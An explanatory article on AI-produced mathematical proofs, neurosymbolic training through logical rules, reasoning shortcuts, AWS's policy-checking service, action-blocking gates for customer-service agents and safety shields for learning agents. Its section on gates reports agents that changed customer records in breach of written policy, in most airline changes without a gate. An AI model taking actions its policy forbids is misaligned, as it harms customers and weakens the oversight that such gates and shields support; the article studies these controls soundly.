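Checking a proof without a certificate can take months. One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that the proof was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. OpenAI has also claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are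 convinced it is correct.

### Proofs that start in code

Formal systems can find new proofs too. The blog engineer-news (2026) reports that a successor to AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as computer code, with no complete version in prose. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code ran to 17 million lines, and that his colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, reduced it to about 76,000 within days. They could cut this much because a computer rechecks the proof after every change, whereas experts would have to referee a prose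 proof again after cuts that large.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking tools on the short version and found no errors, and Sutherland's independent checks were also favourable. It isn't clear from the code whether Claude first worked out the argument in prose. Rubinstein has been using three AI systems to turn the proof into an explanation that mathematicians can follow. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

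## Digit addition and driving: networks trained through logical rules

There is no exact definition of the pen strokes that make a 7, as there is of an even number in Lean, so networks learn to recognise handwritten digits from examples. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connected such a network to logical rules and trained it through them, which makes the system neurosymbolic in the strict sense.

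Their main example is addition. The program receives two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and has to give their sum. In training it gets only the sum, say 8, and no label for either image. A programmer writes the rule for addition by hand:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". Images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z is A + B. The symbol `digit` is a neural predicate, which means a network estimates whether it holds. For each image, the network returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

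### How a sum trains a digit reader

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. A partly trained network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3, 0.3 of being an 8 and 0.1 of being a 5. It gives the second 0.7 for a 5, 0.2 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 0. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, but only three of them have any probability here:

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---:|
| 3 + 5 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
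| 8 + 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| 5 + 3 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The program therefore gives the correct sum a probability of 0.47, and training pushes this closer to 1. Raising the probability that the first image is a 3 by 0.01 adds 0.007 to the total, because the second image is a 5 with probability 0.7. The same increase for an 8 adds only 0.001. Since the ten probabilities for the first image must add up to 1, training raises the probability of a 3 and lowers those of an 8 and a 5. After thousands of such pairs, the network can read single digits, although nobody labelled them individually.

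Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. The ordinary network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

The rule also makes the system more flexible when a task is an unusual size. With a small change to the program, a network that had trained only on single digits could add three-digit numbers. Its accuracy was somewhat lower because it had to read six images correctly instead of two, but the ordinary network couldn't do the task at all. In another test, the program contained a sorting procedure and a network learned when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of up to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error.

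### The number of possible readings

A pair of *n*-digit numbers has 10<sup>2*n*</sup> possible readings, or 100 for single digits and 100 million for four-digit numbers. Once the sum is known, most of these readings are impossible. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that two digits can add up to 13 in six ways and two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of ways by about ten.

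Summing the probabilities of all the readings that satisfy a rule is weighted model counting, where a "model" is a setting of the symbols that makes a formula true. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, and training repeats it for every example.

Addition is much easier than the general case because a program can work through the columns from right to left. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, and only the probability of a carry has to pass to the next column. Four-digit numbers then need at most 800 combinations instead of 100 million, and the result is exactly the same. For 15-digit numbers, the limit is 3,000. Van Krieken and colleagues write that exact inference on numbers of this length would require enumerating about 10<sup>15</sup> options for each sum, but that applies to a program that lists complete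 numbers instead of working by column. For many other rules, no such shortcut exists or nobody has found one.

### Compiling the rules once

DeepProbLog reduces the repeated work by compiling each formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm. On a given night, the chance of a burglary is 0.1 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.2. Either sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and calls if she hears it.

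Simply adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count nights with both events twice. Compilation rewrites the condition as "a burglary, or an earthquake without a burglary", so that the alternatives never overlap. A computer can then replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication:

$$0.5\times(0.1+0.9\times 0.2)=0.14$$

Finding such a form is #P-hard, and the circuit can be exponentially larger than the original formula. But once the circuit is built, evaluating it takes time proportional to its size, and the same circuit can be reused during training with new probabilities from the network.

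Circuits also used to run badly on graphics processors, which are fast when they apply one operation to many numbers at once. The connections in a circuit are sparse and irregular, so most software evaluated one node at a time, often on an ordinary processor. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) sort the nodes into layers by their distance from the inputs, and a graphics processor then computes the nodes in each layer in parallel. They also merge parts that several circuits share, such as the 19 circuits for the possible sums of two digits. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over earlier software, which refutes some researchers' view that circuits were too sparse for such hardware. The method still doesn't help when a circuit is too large to build.

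The form of the rule can matter more than the software. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) timed DeepProbLog against Scallop, a system that can keep only the most probable proofs. On digit addition, both systems took about 6 milliseconds per training example. When the task was to decide whether an image contained a red shape above a blue circle, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per training example and Scallop took 13. An image with five shapes has 20 ordered pairs, any of which could make the answer yes, and several can do so at once. These alternatives overlap, as the burglary and the earthquake do, but there are many more of them.

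### Learning to approximate the count

Van Krieken and colleagues replace the exact count with a second network, which learns to predict the sum from the digit probabilities. To train it, their system makes up probabilities, draws digits at random from them, and adds the digits with ordinary arithmetic. These examples need no images, so they can cover far more cases than the image data. For 15-digit numbers, the image training set contained 2,000 sums out of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible ones.

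The method handled sums of 15-digit numbers, compared with four digits for competing systems, and was about as accurate as exact inference. Two other results are better evidence that approximation is useful, because the column method makes long addition easy. The method could check whether a completed 9 × 9 Sudoku of handwritten digits followed the rules, up from 4 × 4, and find shortest paths on 30 × 30 maps, up from 12 × 12.

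Any error in an approximated probability also affects the direction of training, so it can make the network learn the wrong thing. Even so, Van Krieken and colleagues can set the probability of impossible choices to zero, which guarantees that the final output obeys the rules. For example, if the sum of two digits starts with 1, its second digit can't be 9, because the largest possible sum is 18.

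In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) dispute the common claim that neurosymbolic systems cannot scale. Some methods calculate a lower and an upper bound on a probability and narrow the gap until time runs out. If a car must stop whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, bounds of 2% and 9% are enough to decide that it must stop. In protein design, researchers have trained on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids by predicting each amino acid from the others, and used an exact solver only to produce the final design. Marra and colleagues also note that rough estimates may be good enough for training, whereas certifying a system's decisions in use can take much more computation.

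### Correct sums, wrong digits

A network in these systems can also satisfy every rule while its symbols have the wrong meanings, and more computation would not solve this problem. In an example from Marra and colleagues, the program receives three images, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

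Such reasoning shortcuts can also occur when the training data includes the sums. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses a test with only four kinds of example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Let *f*(*d*) be the digit that the network reports for an image of *d*. The first two examples force *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1, but the others require only that

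$$f(2)+f(3)=5,\qquad f(2)+f(4)=6$$

A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every sum right. *f*(2) can be any digit from 0 to 5, so there are six solutions, five of which misread the digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a similar task as a system of four equations with five unknowns.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how badly networks can misread digits while still getting the sums right. They trained on 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A network can then swap even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. On F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false detections, DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on sums and 0.1 on digits. A related method, which penalises rule-breaking outputs during training, scored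 99.3 on sums and 0.2 on digits.

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as an unintended set of meanings that fits the training data as well as any other. Longer training can't remove it because no error remains to correct.

Ordinary digit addition, with all 100 pairs in the training data, is safer. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) calls it provably free of shortcuts. Two 7s add up to 14, so a network that reads every 7 in the same way has to read it as a 7. But this holds only if the network reads each image separately. When Marconato and colleagues let a network read both images together, it could report a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. Even though the data covered every pair, between 83% and 100% of the systems they trained this way had a shortcut, depending on the method, compared with none of the systems that read the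 images separately.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Misread digits are harmless, but Marconato and colleagues describe a car with the same problem. The rule is that it must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road. The training data shows camera images and whether the car should stop. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always makes the right decision. Suppose someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but still has to stop for pedestrians:

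| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, empty road | Neither | Drives, correctly | Drives, correctly |
| Red light, empty road | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives, correctly |
| Green light, pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |
| Red light, pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |

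The new rule is correct, and the program applies it correctly. A shield that blocked unsafe actions would not help either if it relied on the same network's symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that more data of the same kind doesn't remove the shortcut, even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct and the confused network make the same decision in all of them.

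The ability to swap in a new rule without retraining is a main attraction of combining logic with networks, but here it causes the accident. Marra and colleagues conclude that, in general, a formal guarantee covers what the user wants only if the specification captures it and the network's symbols have the meanings the specification requires.

The emergency vehicle is a thought experiment, but Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes. The system chooses among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It first predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and the rules then determine the actions. For example, the rules forbid stopping and moving forward at once. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs. The last row shows a model without logical rules, which learns from concept labels and combines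 the concepts in a weighted sum.

| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepProbLog with action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| The same, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Model without logical rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

(The entropy penalty discourages the network from giving the same concepts for almost every scene.)

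With action labels only, the concept score varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 6.2 points), while the action score hardly changed (0.1). Equally good driving decisions were therefore possible with quite different meanings for the concepts. Shortcuts probably explain most of the 21-point difference between the first and third rows, but not the whole shortfall, since even concept labels raised the score only to about 60.

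The model without logical rules predicted concepts at least as well as every version of DeepProbLog, and predicted actions better than the versions with concept labels. So the logic didn't help the network recognize what was in the scene in this test. DeepProbLog's remaining advantage is that its outputs always satisfy the rules, but only as applied to the symbols it predicts.

### What the remedies cost

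Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they take a lot of human labour. For 1,000 driving scenes, annotators would have to make 21,000 yes-or-no judgements about concepts, on top of 4,000 about actions. The labels also have to be correct. Many scenes were wrongly annotated as lacking the concepts relevant to turning left, and the network learned to report those concepts as absent.

Labelling can take much less work when the examples of a concept look alike. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes networks that compare each new image with labelled prototypes. For the test with even and odd digits, it uses one labelled image per digit, or ten in all. It reports fewer shortcuts on BDD-OIA as well. But one example represents handwritten 3s better than it represents pedestrians, who may be children, cyclists pushing bikes or figures half hidden by a van.

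Training on a second task can replace concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to predict both the sum and the product of two digits. If the sum is 8, the digits could be 3 and 5 or 8 and 0, but a product of 15 leaves only 3 and 5. All three methods tested had a digit score of about 0 when trained on sums alone and at least 98.3 when trained on both tasks. In the driving case, training the network on decisions for both ordinary and emergency vehicles would likewise teach it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. But someone has to think of the second task in advance, which is difficult if the network will be used in an atypical way.

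Remedies that need no labels were less reliable. One requires the network to reconstruct the image from the digits it predicts, so that it can't treat two different digits as the same. On the test with even and odd digits, neither this remedy nor the entropy penalty, nor the two together, raised DeepProbLog's digit score above 0.2. When some concept labels were added, the score reached 96.2. The best combination differed between methods, and Marconato and colleagues found no general rule for choosing it.

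Large pretrained networks can also save labour. Models that connect images with language can often recognise a pedestrian without further training, and Marra and colleagues describe methods that use such models to label concepts automatically. They warn that any mismatch between the pretrained model's concepts and the intended ones may carry over. Users can also correct individual concepts while the system runs, provided that a person can understand those concepts.

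### Do names make a model understandable?

Symbols with names such as "pedestrian" look easier to understand than the numbers inside an ordinary network. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this impression comes mostly from the names. He uses a well-known kind of causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on these names, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

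Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean finding out what its internal variables correspond to in the world. A variable called "tree" may not correspond to trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking an unnamed part of a neural network. He suggests that people may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because when the parts have no names, it is obvious that people don't know what they represent.

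Reasoning shortcuts support his argument, since a variable called "pedestrian" may have little to do with pedestrians. But the driving experiment also shows that names are useful, because researchers can test whether a variable matches its name. Marconato and colleagues did this for 21 named variables, using annotated scenes. With an unnamed neuron, a researcher first has to guess what it might represent.

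Several people who replied to Wentworth accepted his point but thought his title was too strong, because they saw the difference as one of degree. One compared models by their number of unlabelled parameters. A logical or probabilistic model with five is clearly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but people will understand neither model if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

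Another reply was that explicit structure helps even without reliable names. Researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference, and with a probabilistic model they know the method from the start. Marra and colleagues make a similar but more limited claim. An explicit rule lets people trace how a decision followed from the symbols, but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

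The replies disagreed about whether this advantage holds as models grow. A defender of symbolic models pointed to game engines and epidemic simulators, which are large and useful but still understandable. But people wrote those programs by hand and chose the names as they went, as Cyc's staff did for common sense. A program that learned its own model of the everyday world might contain billions of variables, and annotators could check only a small sample of them the way Marconato and colleagues checked 21.

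## Company policies translated into logic

A company's rules on leave or refunds need far fewer variables than a model of the everyday world, so its staff can name each variable and check what it means. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), relies on this small number of variables to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. AWS released the service in August 2025 with a post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*.

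### One leave rule, step by step

Suppose a staff handbook contains this invented rule: "Full-time employees with more than a year's service may take unpaid leave if they give reasonable notice." As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, language models turn the document into variables, each with a type and an English description, and into rules that connect them. The result might be:

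```
isFullTime        true/false    The employee works full-time
tenureMonths      whole number  Complete months of employment
reasonableNotice  true/false    The employee gave reasonable notice
mayTakeLeave      true/false    The employee may take unpaid leave

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) reasonableNotice)
    mayTakeLeave)
```

The arrow means "if … then", with the condition first. People then review the rules using links to the original sentences and example cases that a solver generates. One case might be an employee who may take leave after three months. The rule allows this because it grants leave to some people without refusing it to anyone else. A reviewer who understands the handbook to mean "only if" has to add a second rule in the other direction. Without it, the service could never refute a chatbot's answer that promised leave too early.

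An employee asks, "I'm full-time and I've been here for two years. Can I take leave in March?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes." Language models translate this exchange into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 24`, and the claim `mayTakeLeave = true`. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the answer is "valid". The solver also looks for a case in which the rules, premises and claim all hold. If there is none, the answer is "invalid".

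Here it finds both kinds of case, because the employee hasn't mentioned notice. The result is "satisfiable", which means the answer could be right or wrong. The service only reports this result, and AWS suggests that the company's application then ask the user for clarification.

### What counts as reasonable

Suppose the employee adds that she gave three weeks' notice. The translating models have to classify that as reasonable or not. By default, three models translate each answer, and their translations must match. If one sets `reasonableNotice` to false and the other two set it to true, the result is "translation ambiguous".

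A reviewer could avoid this by replacing the variable with `noticeDays` and requiring at least 30. With rules in both directions, the service would then give these results for a full-time employee with two years' service:

| Notice | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Yes | Valid |
| 21 days | Yes | Invalid |
| Not mentioned | Yes | Satisfiable |
| One day, because her father had a stroke | No | Valid |

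The last result follows from the formal rule, but many managers would consider a day's notice reasonable in an emergency. Putting a number in the rule removed the ambiguity by changing the policy. Leaving the condition in English, as Logitext does, would keep the policy's meaning, but people would still disagree about it.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a workflow, added in June 2026, that automatically rewrites variable descriptions so that fewer translations are ambiguous. A more specific description makes the models more likely to agree on a translation, but they could agree on one the company didn't intend.

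Some details may have no variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may mark the claim as valid. It lists the parts it couldn't translate, but the application has to act on that list.

### Ten wrong approvals and 962 missed ones

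Amazon's researchers first described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). A later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports a test on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents, adapted from a public dataset called ConditionalQA. 377 of the answers are correct and 186 are not, mostly because the researchers removed a necessary condition or changed the answer. They tested each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using automatically generated rules that nobody had reviewed.

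The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers by reading the policy as text.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon's service, three matching translations | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 7.6% |
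| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 7.3% |

With its default setting, the service failed to confirm 85% of the correct answers, but An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of *all* decisions that are not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689), which differs from its meaning in logic. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They chose it because companies want to know how often any given request leads to a wrong approval. A user who has received an approved answer would care more about the 5.6% of approvals that were wrong.

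Requiring three matching translations cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved correct ones. It takes three model calls instead of one, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds. With a single translation, the service's approvals were no more reliable than those of Sonnet 4.5, which approved almost twice as many correct answers. Even the difference between 5.6% and 7.6% could be due to chance, since there were few errors and each answer counts three times.

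Human review seems to help more. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. But the test included only 18 wrong answers, and a system that approved 10% of wrong answers would still have a 15% chance of approving none. Long policies also take a lot of work to review. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take about three working weeks at five minutes each.

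The solver's explanations can also help a chatbot revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9% to 46%. The service's own approval doesn't establish that the revised answers were correct. Better evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable. After up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to only one of them, while the language-model methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

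### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In An and colleagues' test, the service detected 14.9% of correct responses. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, compared with 67% for approving every answer. The 99% figure probably refers to soundness as An and colleagues define it.

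No independent group seems to have published a test of the service. The test set that An and colleagues used isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat their measurements.

### Rules that block an agent's actions

A customer service agent can wrongly cancel a booking as well as give a wrong answer about it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compile a written policy into rules that check the agent's actions before they happen. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights on basic economy bookings. The agent then receives an error message with the relevant clause and can try something else. The program that applies the rules, called a gate, uses facts from tool results and the customer's messages, but never from the agent's own claims.

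Yu and colleagues used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Their agent, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, always had the policy in its prompt. They compared its behaviour with and without the gate:

| | Airline, text only | Airline, with gate | Shop, text only | Shop, with gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes to customer records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
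| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of handwritten rules, so that the gate wasn't evaluated by its own rules. These separate rules cover only 16 clauses of the airline's policy and 11 of the shop's. Overall task completion did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but on the airline tasks the agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times.

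The gate checks each change in microseconds without calling a language model. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check every change instead, as an earlier system does, the simulations took 74% longer.

Some of the airline results may be due to the agent doing less. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the gate raised task completion from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. But the agent made only 28 changes in those runs, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. Apparently the right response to many of these customers was to leave the booking alone. Gemma and Llama are also weak models by late 2026 standards, and a stronger agent would probably break fewer rules by itself and gain less from a gate.

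*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a language model to translate policies into Datalog, a logic language for facts and if-then rules. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, its checks raised the number of successful attempts on six airline and shop tasks from 52 to 88 out of 90. The researchers selected these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how much a typical task would benefit.

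### Rules that can't work, and rules that do the opposite

Before using the compiled rules, Yu and colleagues ran a program that checks for structural defects. It found them in 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent could use any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. A program can catch this mistake by comparing the rule with a list of tools, without interpreting the policy.

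A mistranslated rule can also be workable. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade requesting payment *while* a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay works well for common situations, but an error that affects only an unusual case may not show up in any recorded conversation.

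The compiler can also miss a clause. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Translation worked much better in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), where a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

### Is the rule the policy?

A solver can guarantee that an answer follows from the formal rules, but whether those rules match the company's policy depends on the translation and on the people who review it. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, says in El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* that defining what to prove is by far the hardest part. Even a trained network whose symbols had exactly their intended meanings would not solve this, because the policy's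 text may allow several readings.

An example in An and colleagues' paper depends on such a reading. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park. Paying in cash costs $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. But the park sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using them reduces her discount but lowers the total to $35.34. The service correctly finds that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the rules, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both miss the cheaper option.

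The total of $35.34 assumes that the park's 10% tax on the "final expense" applies to what the visitor spends after credits. If the tax applies to the admission price before credits, the total with credits is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic would be correct in either case.

The policies in Yu and colleagues' experiments require an agent to get the customer's approval before making a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" to a list of three changes covers all three. For their main results, Yu and colleagues assume that each change needs its own "yes". If one is enough, the airline agent without the gate broke the rules in 36.8% of its changes instead of 66.3%. For the shop, the gate's advantage in completing tasks without a violation shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7, which is not statistically significant.

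Exceptions cause a different problem. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then allows refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied someone boarding. The service turned both passages into strict rules, which contradict each other for that passenger. Carl's exception to the rule that people love their children causes the same difficulty. Cyc would treat the general rule as a default, but Amazon's logic has no defaults, so a reviewer has to write the exception into the rule. The service reports the conflict as "impossible", but it can't detect a misreading that leads to no contradiction.

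Testing a translated rule on a few cases may not reveal an error. If a translation changed "more than 12 months" to "at least 12 months", only an employee with exactly 12 months' service would get a different result. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, some of them at AWS, compared 950 translations by language models with reference formulas. In 260 cases, the solver gave the same verdict on both, although they weren't logically equivalent.

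In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a safeguard that translates a formula back into English, formalises the English again and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Singh and colleagues measured how often different checks rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, where guessing scores 0.5. Back-translation scored 0.578 on one set of examples. On the full set of 950, agreement among five translations scored 0.863, and a language model trained to recognise faithful translations scored 0.961. The trained model could warn reviewers about suspicious rules, but it can also be wrong.

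## Shields and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The gate that Yu and colleagues built for customer service agents blocks actions that immediately break a rule. But some actions break no rule at first and make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car driving towards a cliff at 100 km/h is still on solid ground ten metres from the edge, but it can no longer stop in time.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) dealt with such cases by planning ahead. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it normally has to make mistakes before it can avoid them. A shield restricts the agent, both during and after training, to actions that a program has determined in advance to be safe.

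### A robot, a cart and a dead end

To build a shield, people write a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The rule is in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every step" and **X** means "at the next step", so the rule that a robot must never crash is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{crash}$$

Here is an invented map of a small storeroom, with `#` for walls and D for a dead end:

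```
#  D  #
1  2  3
8  #  4
7  6  5
```

A robot shares the room with a cart. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and then the cart does the same. They crash if they end up in the same cell. The model allows the cart any of these moves and does not predict which one it will make.

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and the cart is in cell 4. If the robot enters D, the cart can move to 3. If the robot then returns to 2, the cart can hit it there. If it instead waits in D, the cart can move to 2 and then hit it there on the third step. A program that looked only two steps ahead would miss this crash and let the robot enter D.

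To find such traps, a program treats the situation as a game in which the cart tries to cause a crash. There are 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of positions, and nine of them are crashes. Working backwards from these, the program marks a pair as lost if, whatever the robot does, the cart can reach a crash or another lost pair. It first marks the robot in D with the cart in 2, then the robot in D with the cart in 1 or 3, and then finds no more. The other 69 pairs form the safe set *W*. From any of them, the robot can avoid a crash forever. In each situation *s*, the shield allows

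$$\{\,a : \text{every possible result of action } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W\,\}$$

For a robot in cell 2, this gives:

| Cart's position | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Right |
| 8 | Right, wait |
| 5, 6 or 7 | Left, right, up into D, wait |
| 4 | Left, wait |
| 3 | Left |

The shield blocks an action only if, in the model, that action could lead to a crash that the robot couldn't later prevent. But it also keeps the robot out of D when D isn't on the real cart's planned route, because the model doesn't include that route.

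In another example, Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\bigr)$$

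If the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The resulting game has 602 states. Solving it shows that the valve must not be opened above 93 litres, since at 94 litres three seconds of full inflow could bring the tank to 100. Nobody had to write this limit into the rule. Within these limits, the agent learns which water levels save energy.

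### How the number of states grows

The storeroom has 81 joint positions, but four moving objects on a grid of 100 cells have

$$100^4 = 100{,}000{,}000$$

A computer that checked a million positions a second would need 100 seconds to check them all once. Adding a fifth object raises the number to 10 billion, which would take almost three hours. With four objects, splitting each cell into four for greater precision gives 25.6 billion positions. Rules about the past increase the number further, because the program also has to track facts such as how long the valve has been open.

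Computing a separate shield for each pairing of the robot with a cart leaves fewer positions to check, but this shortcut can fail when two carts together trap a robot that could avoid either one alone. With three carts, there are three pairs with 10,000 positions each, or 30,000 in all. Suppose the robot is in cell 6 of the storeroom, with one cart in cell 5 and another in cell 7. The shield for the first cart allows only a move towards cell 7, and the shield for the second allows only a move towards cell 5, so no move satisfies both.

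A good abstraction avoids this by dropping only what doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block on a map of 480 × 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. A desktop computer built the shield in two seconds.

### What the first shields achieved

The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues ran four other tests:

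| Task | Safety rule | Time to build the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations, but only one version found the best path |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without rescued divers | – | No violations, similar score |
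| Water tank | No overflow, no empty tank, no rapid switching | Under 1 s | Best policy reached sooner |

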